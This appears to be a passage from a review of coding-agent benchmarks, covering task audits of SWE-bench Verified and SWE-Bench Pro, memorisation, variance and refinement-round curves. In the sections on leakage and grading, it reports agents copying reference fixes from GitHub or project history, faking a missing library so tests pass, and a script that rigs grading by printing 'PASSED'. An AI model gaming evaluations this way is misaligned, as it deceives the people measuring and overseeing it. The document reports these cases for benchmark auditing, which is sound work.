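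The last two rows are also hard to interpret. Patches written with the location given were partly right less often than patches written without it, and knowing the right file is unlikely to make a model worse. Both configurations come from kGym, an older platform for kernel repair, and they probably differ from the others in more than the location. Even with the functions named, more than a third of the patches did not edit exactly those functions. PatchEval's comparison is better controlled because the same agents ran with and without the location.

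A single location isn't enough for some of the kernel fixes. Eighteen of the 80 spanned several files and 31 spanned several functions, and no searching configuration found the complete set for any of them. The patches left out places that needed to change but didn't stray into unrelated code. PatchEval shows the same pattern even when the agent knows the location. On average, the 13 models and agents that Wei and colleagues tested repaired 41.5 of the 202 flaws with a one-file fix, 1.3 of the 21 that needed two files, and none of the seven that needed more.

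### What has changed since 2024

Failing to find the right file now prevents fewer bug fixes, at least in ordinary Python projects. In *LLM-based Agents for Automated Bug Fixing*, Meng, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared six of the leading agents on SWE-bench Verified, when success rates still varied widely between agents. They measured how often each agent found the right files and the right *code symbols*, meaning classes, functions, methods and top-level statements, and concluded that finding the right symbol mattered more than finding the right file or line. They also scored each bug report by how much it revealed, giving three points for a stack trace that named the code to change and none if the report had no useful clue.

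According to Tian and colleagues, the best systems now solve nearly 95% of SWE-bench Verified. They can hardly do that without finding suitable code in almost every task, although they may remember some of the fixes from their training data. Most harnesses still search by plain text, so much of the improvement probably comes from models that choose better search terms and use what they read better. This improvement hasn't carried over to the kernel. In the study of 80 crashes, the two newest agents found a correct file about as often as a model given a single prompt and no tools, perhaps because the crash report already names the files that a model would try first.

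Repair has improved as well. *ExploreRepair* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models the location of 169 of PatchEval's flaws. These models had less information than those of 2025, with no description of the flaw and no proof of concept. A single agent repaired 32.5% of the flaws with GPT-5.6 Luna and 57.4% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The full system has three agents separately examine the project's structure, the developers' intentions and ways to trigger the flaw, then merges their patches. It repaired 39.6% and 71.6% with the same two models, respectively. The best result of 2025, with the location but without feedback, was 23%. The sets of flaws are not identical, and newer models may have seen more of the official fixes in training, but these factors are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

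With *R* now at 57%, perfect repair would multiply the number of fixed flaws by about 1.7, the same gain perfect search would have given SWE-agent in 2025. If search has not improved much for flaws like these, it limits strong agents about as much as repair does. The crash-stack results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that this is most likely when the symptom is far from the cause.

Bugs whose fix lies far from the crash are a minority, but people find them hard too. Of the 6,946 kernel bugs, 10.3% were fixed outside the directory where the crash appeared. These fixes took a median of 55 days, compared with 33 for the rest. In one case, the kernel crashed while reading the options for attaching a file system, but the fault was in the security layer, where several modules disagreed about what a return value meant.

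## What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark score depends on the model, the tasks, what the agent can see and do, the grading, and chance. For example, SWE-agent was tested on the PatchEval benchmark in a setting where it had to find the flaws itself. With the same model, it repaired nearly three times as many flaws when the harness sent back the result of the benchmark's own checks after a failed patch.

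### How researchers build a patch benchmark

Most patch benchmarks follow the recipe of SWE-bench:

1. The builders collect bugs that a project has already fixed, together with the maintainers' fix and tests.
2. They take the code as it stood before the fix and package it in a container, a sealed environment with everything the program needs to build and run. Le and colleagues, at Northwestern University, kept only projects that build and run their tests within half an hour.
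3. They decide what the agent receives. SWE-bench provides the bug report and the code. Other benchmarks add a crashing input, build commands or a list of requirements.
4. They set limits on time, money or steps. PatchBench allows most agents $5 per task.
5. They run the checks on the reference patch, which has to pass, and on the unrepaired code, which has to fail.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) defines a sound task as one that accepts every patch that satisfies the instruction and rejects every other patch. Step 5 tests this for only two patches. The recipe also favours bugs that came with a test, in projects that still build, so a score is weak evidence of how an agent would perform on neglected code.

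### SWE-bench Verified, 2024 to 2026

Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were flawed. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 of them, with three developers on each task. The developers judged whether the bug report gave enough information and whether the hidden tests might reject a valid fix. In one task, the bug report described a program that ignored an option called `copy`. The hidden test required a warning with the exact wording that the maintainers had chosen in a discussion the agent could not see.

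OpenAI dropped a task if any of three reviewers saw a serious problem with it, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks. The reviewers estimated that 196 of these would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and that 45 would take more than an hour. With the best open-source harness, GPT-4o scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% on the full benchmark. SWE-bench Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, but average scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks.

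On 23 February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. One of its two reasons was that many of the remaining tasks were faulty. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 82 (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details of one particular solution. In 26, the tests checked for behaviour missing from the task description. For example, one task from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes a single bug, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

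The second reason was that some of the tasks and fixes were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, needed a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly require. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the benchmark, so an agent that failed all of them and solved the rest would score about 84%. *SLR-Eval* (2026) reports a best score of 79.2% in December 2025 and 97% in September 2026. A score of 97% requires passing at least 67 of the faulty tasks. An agent may pass some of these by guessing well from the project's conventions, but passing others probably depends on having seen the fix.

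### Two audits of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers instead use SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. According to Scale AI's paper *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's tasks may take a professional engineer hours or days, and every model in the first tests solved fewer than 25% of them. The public part contains 731 tasks from 11 projects. Scale AI holds back the tasks from 12 other projects and 18 private codebases. The best score on the public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

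In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the public tasks for closer review. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken. Human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Most types of fault make scores too low, but the engineers also found that 9.4% of the tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass.

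Dan and colleagues, who work at Scale AI and another company, Reflection AI, then reviewed the whole public set. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the flagged tasks. If an engineer rewrote an instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original nor the reference patch had to solve the task from the new text. The team repaired 391 tasks and dropped 89:

| Fault | Tasks repaired or dropped | Example |
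|---|---|---|
| Grading scripts or container | 247 | An unrelated test in the same file fails, so a correct patch fails too |
| Tests require something unstated | 141 | The test expects the app name `Sample`, but the instruction leads agents to report `Sample.app` |
| Tests too weak | 34 | A storage function that saves nothing passes |
| Instruction gives away the answer | 22 | The text names the code block to change |
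| Instruction contradicts the tests | 15 | The two disagree about the type of an argument |
| Other | 21 | Minor rewording |

These 480 tasks are 66% of the public set, more than twice OpenAI's estimate. In 223 of them, the engineers changed only grading files, often so that a script ran just the relevant tests instead of the project's whole suite. Many of those tasks may have been graded correctly before the change. Excluding all 223 leaves 257 tasks, or 35%, which is close to what OpenAI's engineers found.

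Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the repaired version. Before the repairs, every configuration failed 18 of 27 tasks whose instructions needed correcting, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of them. So by 2026, when the strongest models failed a task in the old version, it was probably more often because the task was faulty than because they lacked skill.

Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every published score should come with an audit trail, including the results of manual review, the precautions against leaks, and a second score on the cleaner tasks if only part of the benchmark is clean. He also criticises OpenAI for publishing its findings on the two benchmarks without labels for individual tasks. A version number would also help, since repairs to a benchmark can change scores by many points. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark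 Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) found neither a release number nor a grader version in the original SWE-bench paper.

### Answers within the agent's reach

The fix for a public bug is usually on the internet. Le and colleagues ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a flaw in xz, a Go package, with web search on, the default setting. After reading the bug report, the agent made four web requests, and the last one fetched the developers' fix. The agent's patch passed the developers' test. Turning off web search doesn't fully prevent this, because an agent with a command line can still download the code.

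Copying solutions from the internet can raise a benchmark score substantially. Dan and colleagues found during their repairs that one frontier model had copied reference patches from GitHub on 351 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 account for 16 percentage points on the 731-task benchmark. Claude Opus 5 did this much less often. With the network open, 32 of its 642 runs contacted code-hosting sites, and 25 downloaded the project that the task came from.

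The fix may also be inside the container. A copy of a project normally includes a history of every change, and unless the builders clean it, that history can contain changes made after the bug report. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) found that models read the human fix in the history on SWE-bench Verified, and that some bug reports spelled out the whole fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the history.

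Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes two precautions, blocking network access and deleting all history after the bug report. But older history can also contain the answer. Le and colleagues describe a bug in bluemonday, a Go package that removes dangerous code from web pages. The bug report mentioned an earlier, related issue, and the agent looked up the change made for that issue and copied it almost line for line. A human developer would do the same, and on a real project it would be good practice. Benchmark builders have to decide whether to measure how well an agent works out a fix or how well it uses everything a project offers.

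An early version of Le and colleagues' harness had a simpler leak. The harness gave the agent full permissions and pointed it to a directory that held the developers' fix and test along with the build scripts. When Le and colleagues recreated this setup for a crash in PHP, the agent's first six actions all involved that directory, and its edits were identical to the fix.

Agents can also interfere with the grading. SWE-Bench Pro used to run its tests in the container where the agent had worked. Dan and colleagues showed that a script could get full marks without editing any source file, by replacing the Python program with one that prints "PASSED". Less blatantly, some real agents that could not download a library made a fake one outside the patch, and the tests passed. The new version copies only the patch to a clean container and grades it there.

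### Time limits, clashing tests and crash inputs

Other flaws in a benchmark lower the score. Claude Code uses a smaller Claude model to check each command for safety before running it. Le and colleagues had not set up access to that model, so every command waited about 120 seconds for a response and then ran anyway. The agent's logs did not show the problem, and the researchers found it only by comparing running times with the record of model requests. On a large project, where an agent runs dozens of commands, the delay can use up the time limit, and the harness then records a failure unrelated to the model's ability.

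The Fiber fix failed because the agent had edited the official test file. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 failed a combined 44 runs on the old SWE-Bench Pro because of similar conflicts.

The form of the crashing input matters too. The agent stopped more crashes when given the readable Go programs in Le and colleagues' set. For the C and C++ bugs, the input is mostly a file of raw bytes, and the agent stopped 92% of the crashes and passed 36% of the developer's tests with or without it. The bug reports already included the memory checker's output, which is far easier to interpret than raw bytes.

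Le and colleagues looked for problems like these in 13 existing benchmarks and datasets. Five are for language-model agents, or researchers commonly use them that way:

| Benchmark | Project history in the container | Internet access | Time limit documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Partly cleaned | Left to the harness | Yes |
| MultiSWE-bench | Complete | Left to the harness | No |
| Agentless | Partly cleaned | None in its fixed workflow | Yes |
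| SEC-bench | Complete | Open by default | No |
| PatchAgent | Partly cleaned | None among the agent's tools | Yes |

Another five are for traditional program-repair tools and can build and test programs but include no agent, and three are collections of data with no way to run anything. None of the 13 blocks internet access at the network level. All five security benchmarks that supply crashing inputs use only binary files. The survey shows which problems are possible in each benchmark, but not how much they have raised or lowered published scores.

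### The same model in another harness

In 2024 the harness could matter more than the model. GPT-4 solved 2.7% of SWE-bench Lite in an early harness that only retrieved code, and 28.3% in a better one. The harness can still have a large effect when resources are limited. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) cites an experiment by Lewis with a small context window, the amount of text that a model can take in at once. Changing how the harness managed that text raised the number of tasks one model solved from 43 to 72 of 169.

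With ample resources, strong models now do about equally well in different harnesses. Dan and colleagues ran three models in mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and another harness, Pi, on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Only the score of Inkling, the weakest of the three, changed much. Token use varied more, with Kimi K3 using 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent.

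Kimi K3, though, scored 8.4 points lower in the Pi harness than in Codex in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), which builds its tasks from people's real sessions with coding agents. This was partly because its timeout rate rose from 6.1% to 12.7%. GPT-5.5's score varied by only about one point on the same tasks. A published score therefore describes a model in a particular harness, with particular limits.

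### Remembered fixes

Blocking a model's internet access doesn't remove what it learned in training. Prathifkumar et al. (2025) cite an estimate that 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified overlaps with the training data of StarCoder, an open code model. The training data of most leading models is secret, so researchers have to look for signs of memorization in the models' output.

OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 knew the fix and had 15 turns to get them to reveal what they remembered. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the pattern that the fix uses to validate usernames. All three models could recite the fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. This is strong evidence that the models had seen those tasks, but it doesn't show how many tasks a model solves only because it remembers them.

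Shen and colleagues compared agents' patches with the developers' patches, using a similarity score between 0 and 1:

$$0.3\,T + 0.3\,K + 0.2\,S + 0.2\,D$$

*T* measures how many short sequences of symbols in the two diffs match, and *K* does the same but gives more weight to the language's keywords. The comparison ignores comments and treats added and removed lines as different. *S* measures how well the syntax trees of the surrounding code match, and *D* compares how values flow through it. A patch that scores above 0.75 counts as likely memorised. The researchers tested this cut-off on 100 patches that three of them had judged by eye. Every patch above it was substantially similar to the developers' patch, as were about 1% of those below it.

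They first applied the measure to the 300 flaws in SEC-bench. In one setting, the model received only the vulnerable code and wrote a patch in one go. In the other, it worked as an agent with the whole project. They later ran the agents on PatchBench as well. The table gives the share of patches above the cut-off:

| Model and its harness | Model alone, SEC-bench | Agent, SEC-bench | Agent, PatchBench |
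|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 8.3% | 22.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 10.7% | 27.7% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenHands | 13.0% | 24.3% | 0.9% |

On average, 25% of the agents' patches on SEC-bench closely matched the developers'. Shen and colleagues suggest that agents score higher than models alone because seeing more of the project helps a model recall the fix. But it also helps an agent work out the right fix, and many memory bugs have one natural repair, such as a bounds check in an obvious place. Agents therefore probably worked out some of the matching patches without recalling them.

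PatchBench makes memorised fixes less useful. It first reverses the developers' fix to get a change that brings the flaw back. It then looks for the newest version of the project in which that change still applies, the original input still causes the crash, and the fix still prevents it. Finally, it rewrites the code around the flaw without changing what the code does, for example by renaming variables, swapping blocks or moving a condition into its own function. The old fix no longer fits, so an agent that remembers it still has to understand the new code.

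The share of close matches fell almost to zero, which suggests that the method works. But PatchBench also contains harder flaws, whose fixes lie away from the crash, and these may explain part of the drop. About 40% of the agents' patches there had a similarity of exactly 0, meaning that they changed different places from the reference patch, and agents may have missed some of the reference patch's places for reasons unrelated to memory. Testing the same flaws with and without the rewriting would separate its effect from that of the harder flaws.

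### Average success and reliability

Suppose one agent has a 60% chance of solving any task, and another always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest. Both score 60%, but a user would notice a big difference. If an agent solves a task with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, it succeeds at least once in *k* runs with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and every time with probability *p*^*k*:

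| | 60% chance on every task | Always the same 60% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in one run, on average | 60% | 60% |
| Solved at least once in five runs | 99.0% | 60% |
| Solved in all five runs | 7.8% | 60% |

The first agent is better for someone who can retry and recognise a good patch, and the second for someone who needs to know in advance which tasks it can handle. *Reliability* means consistency from run to run, which an average score doesn't show.

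Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured it on SWE-bench Verified in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran three models in two harnesses, with two settings for randomness and ten runs of each combination, which made 60,000 runs. These are two of the results, with a last column calculated as if the agent had the same chance on every task:

| Agent | One run | At least once in five | All five | All five, if every task were equally hard |
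|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 10.3% |
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |

Devstral-2's share of tasks solved all five times is much closer to that of an agent that always solves the same tasks, while DeepSWE-preview's is roughly midway between the two extremes. Both solve some tasks every time and rarely or never solve others, and the variation comes from the tasks in between. *AgentLens* (2026) shows the same pattern in five runs of GLM-5.1 on 32 coding scenarios. The agent passed 15 in every run, failed one in every run and varied on 16. The standard deviation of its overall quality score across the runs was only 0.94 on a scale of 100.

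Newer models' results on harder tasks still vary a lot from run to run. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, counting a task as solved if any of three runs succeeded raised scores by 9 to 18 points, to a maximum of 57.3%. Requiring all three runs to succeed lowered them to between 12.4% and 23.8%. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests coding agents on work other than fixing issues, scores were two to three times higher under the first way of counting than the second. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), which ran 45 SWE-bench tasks four times each, the share of tasks solved at least once was 19.4 points higher than the average success rate.

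The "at least once" figures are also optimistic because they rely on the benchmark's hidden tests to identify the successful run. A user without those tests would have to pick it out with the weaker checks available.

Runs differ because a model normally chooses each token partly at random, and an early difference can change everything after it. Runs can still differ with the randomness set to zero, because rounding and the way servers group requests cause small differences. In one Django task, two runs of Qwen3-32B with this setting were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and inserted its code where it broke the program, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

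### How large a difference has to be

A score from a single run has two sources of chance error. The agent may have been lucky on that run, and the benchmark's tasks may be easier or harder for it than other tasks of the same kind. For a benchmark of *N* independent tasks with an average success rate *p*, the combined standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). On 500 tasks, this is 2.2 points for both of the invented agents. The error comes entirely from luck on the run for the agent with a 60% chance on every task, and entirely from the choice of tasks for the other agent.

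Devstral-2 is in between, with about a quarter of its variance coming from differences between runs. The formula gives a total standard error of about 2.2 points, and the model's scores in ten runs had a standard deviation of 1.1. Averaging ten runs would reduce the error from runs to about 0.3 points, but the error from the choice of tasks would stay at about 1.9. Small benchmarks have larger errors. At a score of 60%, the 95% margin is about 4 points either way on 500 tasks and about 9 points on the 112 bugs that Le and colleagues used.

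When two agents attempt the same tasks, most of the error from the choice of tasks cancels out, and random variation between runs matters more. Across the 12 combinations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A new agent that scores two points higher than an old one, with one run of each, may therefore be no better. Detecting a true difference of *d* points 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, takes about 15.7 (*σ*/*d*)² runs of the whole benchmark per agent, where *σ* is the standard deviation between runs. With a typical *σ* of 1.5 points, that means 9 runs per agent to detect a gain of two points and 36 to detect a gain of one.

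A team that compares agents on a single task of its own needs many more runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays and ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times. Scores varied more between identical runs than average scores did between pairings, and comparisons based on three runs of each pairing favoured the weaker one 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that telling the pairings apart would take 39 to 113 runs of each. This was a machine-learning task with a continuous score, so the numbers may not apply to bug fixes.

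The top two systems on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, solved 638 and 636 tasks, a difference too small to show which is better. Dan and colleagues also report that, on the 51 hardest tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 46 and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 30. That gap is too large to be luck, but GPT-6 Astra's 90% score has a plausible range of 79% to 96%, which includes the scores of five of the other ten systems.

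## How much each refinement round adds

A benchmark normally scores only the final patch, so the score doesn't show whether an agent solved a task on its first attempt or its fifth. To measure what later attempts add, researchers grade the code after every refinement round and plot the results as a curve. Not all of them plot the same quantity, and a reader who confuses the quantities can badly misjudge how fast the gains shrink.

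### Three ways to count the same repairs

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) tested seven models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks with tests, allowing up to five attempts at each problem. After a failed attempt, the model received the task, its last program and the error message, and wrote a new version. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 120 problems on its first attempt and 28 more in the four repair rounds, leaving 16 unsolved.

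| Gemini 2.5 Pro | First attempt | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolved before the attempt | 164 | 44 | 28 | 22 | 17 |
| Newly solved | 120 | 16 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Cumulative share solved | 73.2% | 82.9% | 86.6% | 89.6% | 90.2% |
| Points gained | – | 9.8 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Repair rate | – | 36% | 21% | 23% | 6% |

The *cumulative share* is the percentage of all problems solved by the end of a round, and the *points gained* are the rise in that percentage during the round. The repair rate is here the share of still unsolved problems that the round solves. With *N* problems, of which the model first solves *s*₀ on the first attempt and *s*ₖ in round *k*, the three are:

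$$\text{cumulative share} = \frac{s_0 + \dots + s_k}{N} \qquad \text{points gained} = \frac{s_k}{N} \qquad \text{repair rate} = \frac{s_k}{N - s_0 - \dots - s_{k-1}}$$

The points gained in each round equal the repair rate times the percentage of problems still unsolved. In round 1, Gemini repaired 36% of the remaining 26.8%, a gain of 9.8 points. The gain therefore shrinks as fewer problems remain unsolved, even if the repair rate stays the same. Between rounds 2 and 3, it fell from 3.7 to 3.0 points while the repair rate stayed at just over a fifth. The repair rate fell to 6% in round 4, but that is one problem out of 17, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 1% and 27%.

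Some papers instead report the percentage increase over the previous round, or the share of the total gain. The 16 problems that Gemini repaired in round 1 can be reported as a gain of 9.8 percentage points, a repair rate of 36%, an increase of 13%, or 57% of the total gain.

Some of these repairs probably fixed no bug. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first score was low partly because its reasoning text sometimes interfered with the software that extracts the code from its answer.

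### Curves from short programming problems

Most of the published curves come from tasks like these, in which a model writes one function or one small program. Unlike when patching a repository, the model doesn't have to find the code that needs to change, and there is little existing behaviour for it to break.

Kiecker and colleagues ran six set-ups for up to ten repair steps. The tasks were writing code, writing tests and translating code from one language to another, and each set-up ran with three inexpensive models: Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the average increase in the completion rate over the previous step for two contrasting set-ups. One is a plain chat loop that writes tests for Java programs, and the other is OpenCodeInterpreter, a tool that writes short Python functions:

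| Repair step | Plain chat loop | OpenCodeInterpreter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 266.7% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 92.2% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 11.5% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 12.7% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| 6 | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| 7 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| 9 | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These are relative increases, not percentage points. Multiplying them gives the chat loop a final completion rate about ten times its first, so at most about 10% of its first attempts can have succeeded. By the same calculation, the chat loop made about 77% of its total gain in the first three steps and 88% in the first four. OpenCodeInterpreter ended only about 6% above its starting rate, with nearly all of that gain in the first four steps. The calculation is approximate because each figure is an average over three models.

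For a given set-up, the curves had similar shapes across models. In code translation, for example, Qwen3.5 started at about 30% and Gemma 4 at about 85%, but both curves flattened at roughly the same step. Kiecker and colleagues conclude that the design of the loop and its feedback matters more than the model. They didn't repeat the runs, and they point out that stronger models may need fewer steps.

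In Arimbur's experiment, the first two rounds produced between 76% and 95% of the gain from all four rounds for every model, both on HumanEval and on MBPP, a similar set of 257 Python problems. With a limit of ten rounds, their share would probably have been smaller.

Small differences late in a curve may also be noise. In two runs on HumanEval with the same repair prompt and randomness set to zero, Llama 3.3 70B had solved 90.9% of the problems after two rounds in one run and 87.8% in the other. That 3.1-point gap is almost as large as the 3.7 points that rounds 2 to 4 added in the first run. With a prompt that told it to work out the cause of the error before fixing it, the model solved 96.3% after two rounds, so a better prompt may help more than extra rounds with a poor one.

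On harder problems, refinement can keep helping for more rounds. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (Zhang and Kothari, 2026) tested four models on the 32 problems from the exercise site LeetCode that they had failed most often, allowing ten attempts at each, in Python and in Java. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, kept solving more problems over many attempts, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini mostly stopped improving after one or two rounds. In trial runs with the settings later adopted, DeepSeek-R1 solved 22 of the 32 problems within ten attempts, and the median problem took four.

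Part of that gain would have happened without feedback. The researchers chose problems the models had failed, and some of those failures were due to chance, so a fresh attempt would have solved a few.

Two other studies involve existing code. *SAFEdit* (Tarshish, Ezra Gafniel and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4.1 edit programs according to a written instruction, with at most three iterations. The model passed the tests on 51.2% of tasks at the first try and on 68.6% by the end. The 445 tasks are 89 tasks, each written in five human languages, so they provide less evidence than 445 distinct tasks would. *RefactorAssist*, the Java refactoring system, also gained from refinement, though a stronger model diagnosed its failures.

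The clearest exception to early flattening is in *A Benchmark for Language Models in Real-World System Building* (2026), where models repair software that fails to build when moved to a different type of processor. For GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-max, the third iteration added more than the second. A build often stops at its first error, so a model may have to fix one error before the next one appears. The experiment ended after three iterations, so it doesn't show when the gains would have flattened.

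### Why these curves can't fall

In nearly all of these experiments, the loop stops as soon as the code passes, and the problem counts as solved in every later round. The cumulative share of solved problems therefore cannot fall, even if the model would have broken the code in the next round, so the curve cannot be used to estimate the damage rate.

This matters less if damage is rare, and Cuadron and Gupta found that needless repair rounds seldom broke working code. But a loop in ordinary use has no perfect signal for when to stop, so some rounds will start from correct code.

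Refinement also looks more effective than it is, because the feedback usually comes from the same tests that decide the score. Zhang and Kothari's models and SAFEdit's editing agent both received the failing input and the expected output. This feedback can teach a model requirements that the task never stated.

Kiecker and colleagues ran OpenCodeInterpreter once with the tests in its first prompt and once without them. With the tests, the first repair step raised the completion rate by 4.6%. Without them, it raised the rate by 871.4%, or almost tenfold, because nearly all first attempts had failed. Later steps added little in either version. Most of the 871.4% gain therefore came from showing the model what the tests expected, which an agent fixing a new bug can't count on.

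The same problem affects comparisons between systems. SAFEdit beat the best single model on its benchmark by 3.8 points, but that model had one attempt and was given no test results.

### Ten patches per bug

A system with a limited number of patches per bug can use them for more rounds or for more patches in each round. Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues allowed ten patches per bug and compared seven ways of dividing them, from ten patches in a single round to one patch per round for ten rounds. After each round, the system took the patch that the model had ranked first. If that patch failed, the model got back the code of one failing test, or the compiler's errors, and tried again.

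They used three small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, both as released and after *fine-tuning*, which here meant extra training on past bug fixes. One of the two benchmarks was a set of 217 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects. The prompt marked the faulty lines, so the models didn't have to find them. These two results from Defects4J are the number of bugs with at least one plausible patch:

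| Model | Ten patches at once | Two patches per round, five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, as released | 28 | 74 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, fine-tuned on 1,000 fixes | 97 | 63 |

The rounds more than doubled the first model's result but reduced the second's by a third. Fine-tuning had taught DeepSeek-Coder to answer in one go, and the researchers suspect that this also made it worse at using feedback. With five rounds, the model also had only two first attempts instead of ten.

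Llama's result probably exaggerates the value of feedback. To write ten patches at once, the system used *beam search*, which keeps the most likely answers and tends to produce near-copies of one idea. The released models rarely found a plausible patch after the fifth in the list, so their ten patches were much less useful than ten independent attempts. Llama also repaired only 74 bugs, well short of the 103 that its best fine-tuned version repaired with ten patches at once.

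Intermediate splits between initial patches and refinement rounds often did best. On Defects4J, the fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 peaked at two or three rounds, starting with five or six patches. The models tested are all old and small, so these numbers are unlikely to hold for current ones. The experiment is still a reason not to use the same number of rounds everywhere, since the best split depended on the model, its training and the difficulty of the bugs.

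### Rounds on real repositories

Agents that work on whole projects rarely have distinct rounds, so few curves show their results round by round. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, created rounds by running mini-swe-agent up to four times in a row on each of 55 issues from SWE-bench Lite. After each round, they ran the project's tests and recorded the share that passed. They used Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, with five independent runs per issue.

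The table gives the average rise in a run's best score so far, in points. It also gives the share of runs with room to improve whose score rose, which follows from the published figures:

| | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, average gain | 15.6 | 6.8 | 2.9 |
| Sonnet, unfinished runs that improved | 42% | 36% | 22% |
| Haiku, average gain | 9.7 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Haiku, unfinished runs that improved | 16% | 7% | 9% |

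Sonnet's average gain fell by four fifths between the second round and the last, but the share of unfinished runs that improved fell by only about half. Much of the drop in the average gain comes from runs that had already finished and could not improve further. A run counts as improved if it passed more tests than before, which is easier than solving the issue, so these shares are not strict repair rates.

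At most 2.9% of rounds lowered the score. However, the loop stopped once an issue was solved, so the experiment did not test whether further rounds would damage a finished patch.

The researchers scored patches with their own test runner, which at first rejected 23 of 50 patches known to be correct. They fixed the main causes and rebuilt the set of issues from projects the runner could handle, which may have made the set easier than SWE-bench Lite as a whole.

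*PAUSE* (2026) reports a much lower figure for failed runs on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers restarted 223 of these runs from just before the agent's first edit to the source code, with the remaining budget, and nine (4.0%) succeeded. The agent received no report of its earlier failure, so the result suggests that a second try at writing the fix after the same investigation, by itself, fixes few failed runs.

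### Five times the money

Most harnesses limit an agent's spending, not its number of refinement rounds. For PatchBench, Shen and colleagues tested whether the usual limit of $5 per task had held agents back. They gave three agents up to $25 and graded the patch that each had at every $5 mark:

| Agent | Solved with $5 | Best result with up to $25 | Tasks on which $5 ran out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% | 61.5% | 6.6% |
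| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 56.8% | 58.2% | 8.9% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.1% | 46.4% | 5.6% |

Codex's score reached 61.5% at $15 and did not improve with another $10 of spending. In total, it gained five of the 213 tasks. The score could have fallen, because the agents never saw the hidden checks and might have replaced a good patch with a bad one.

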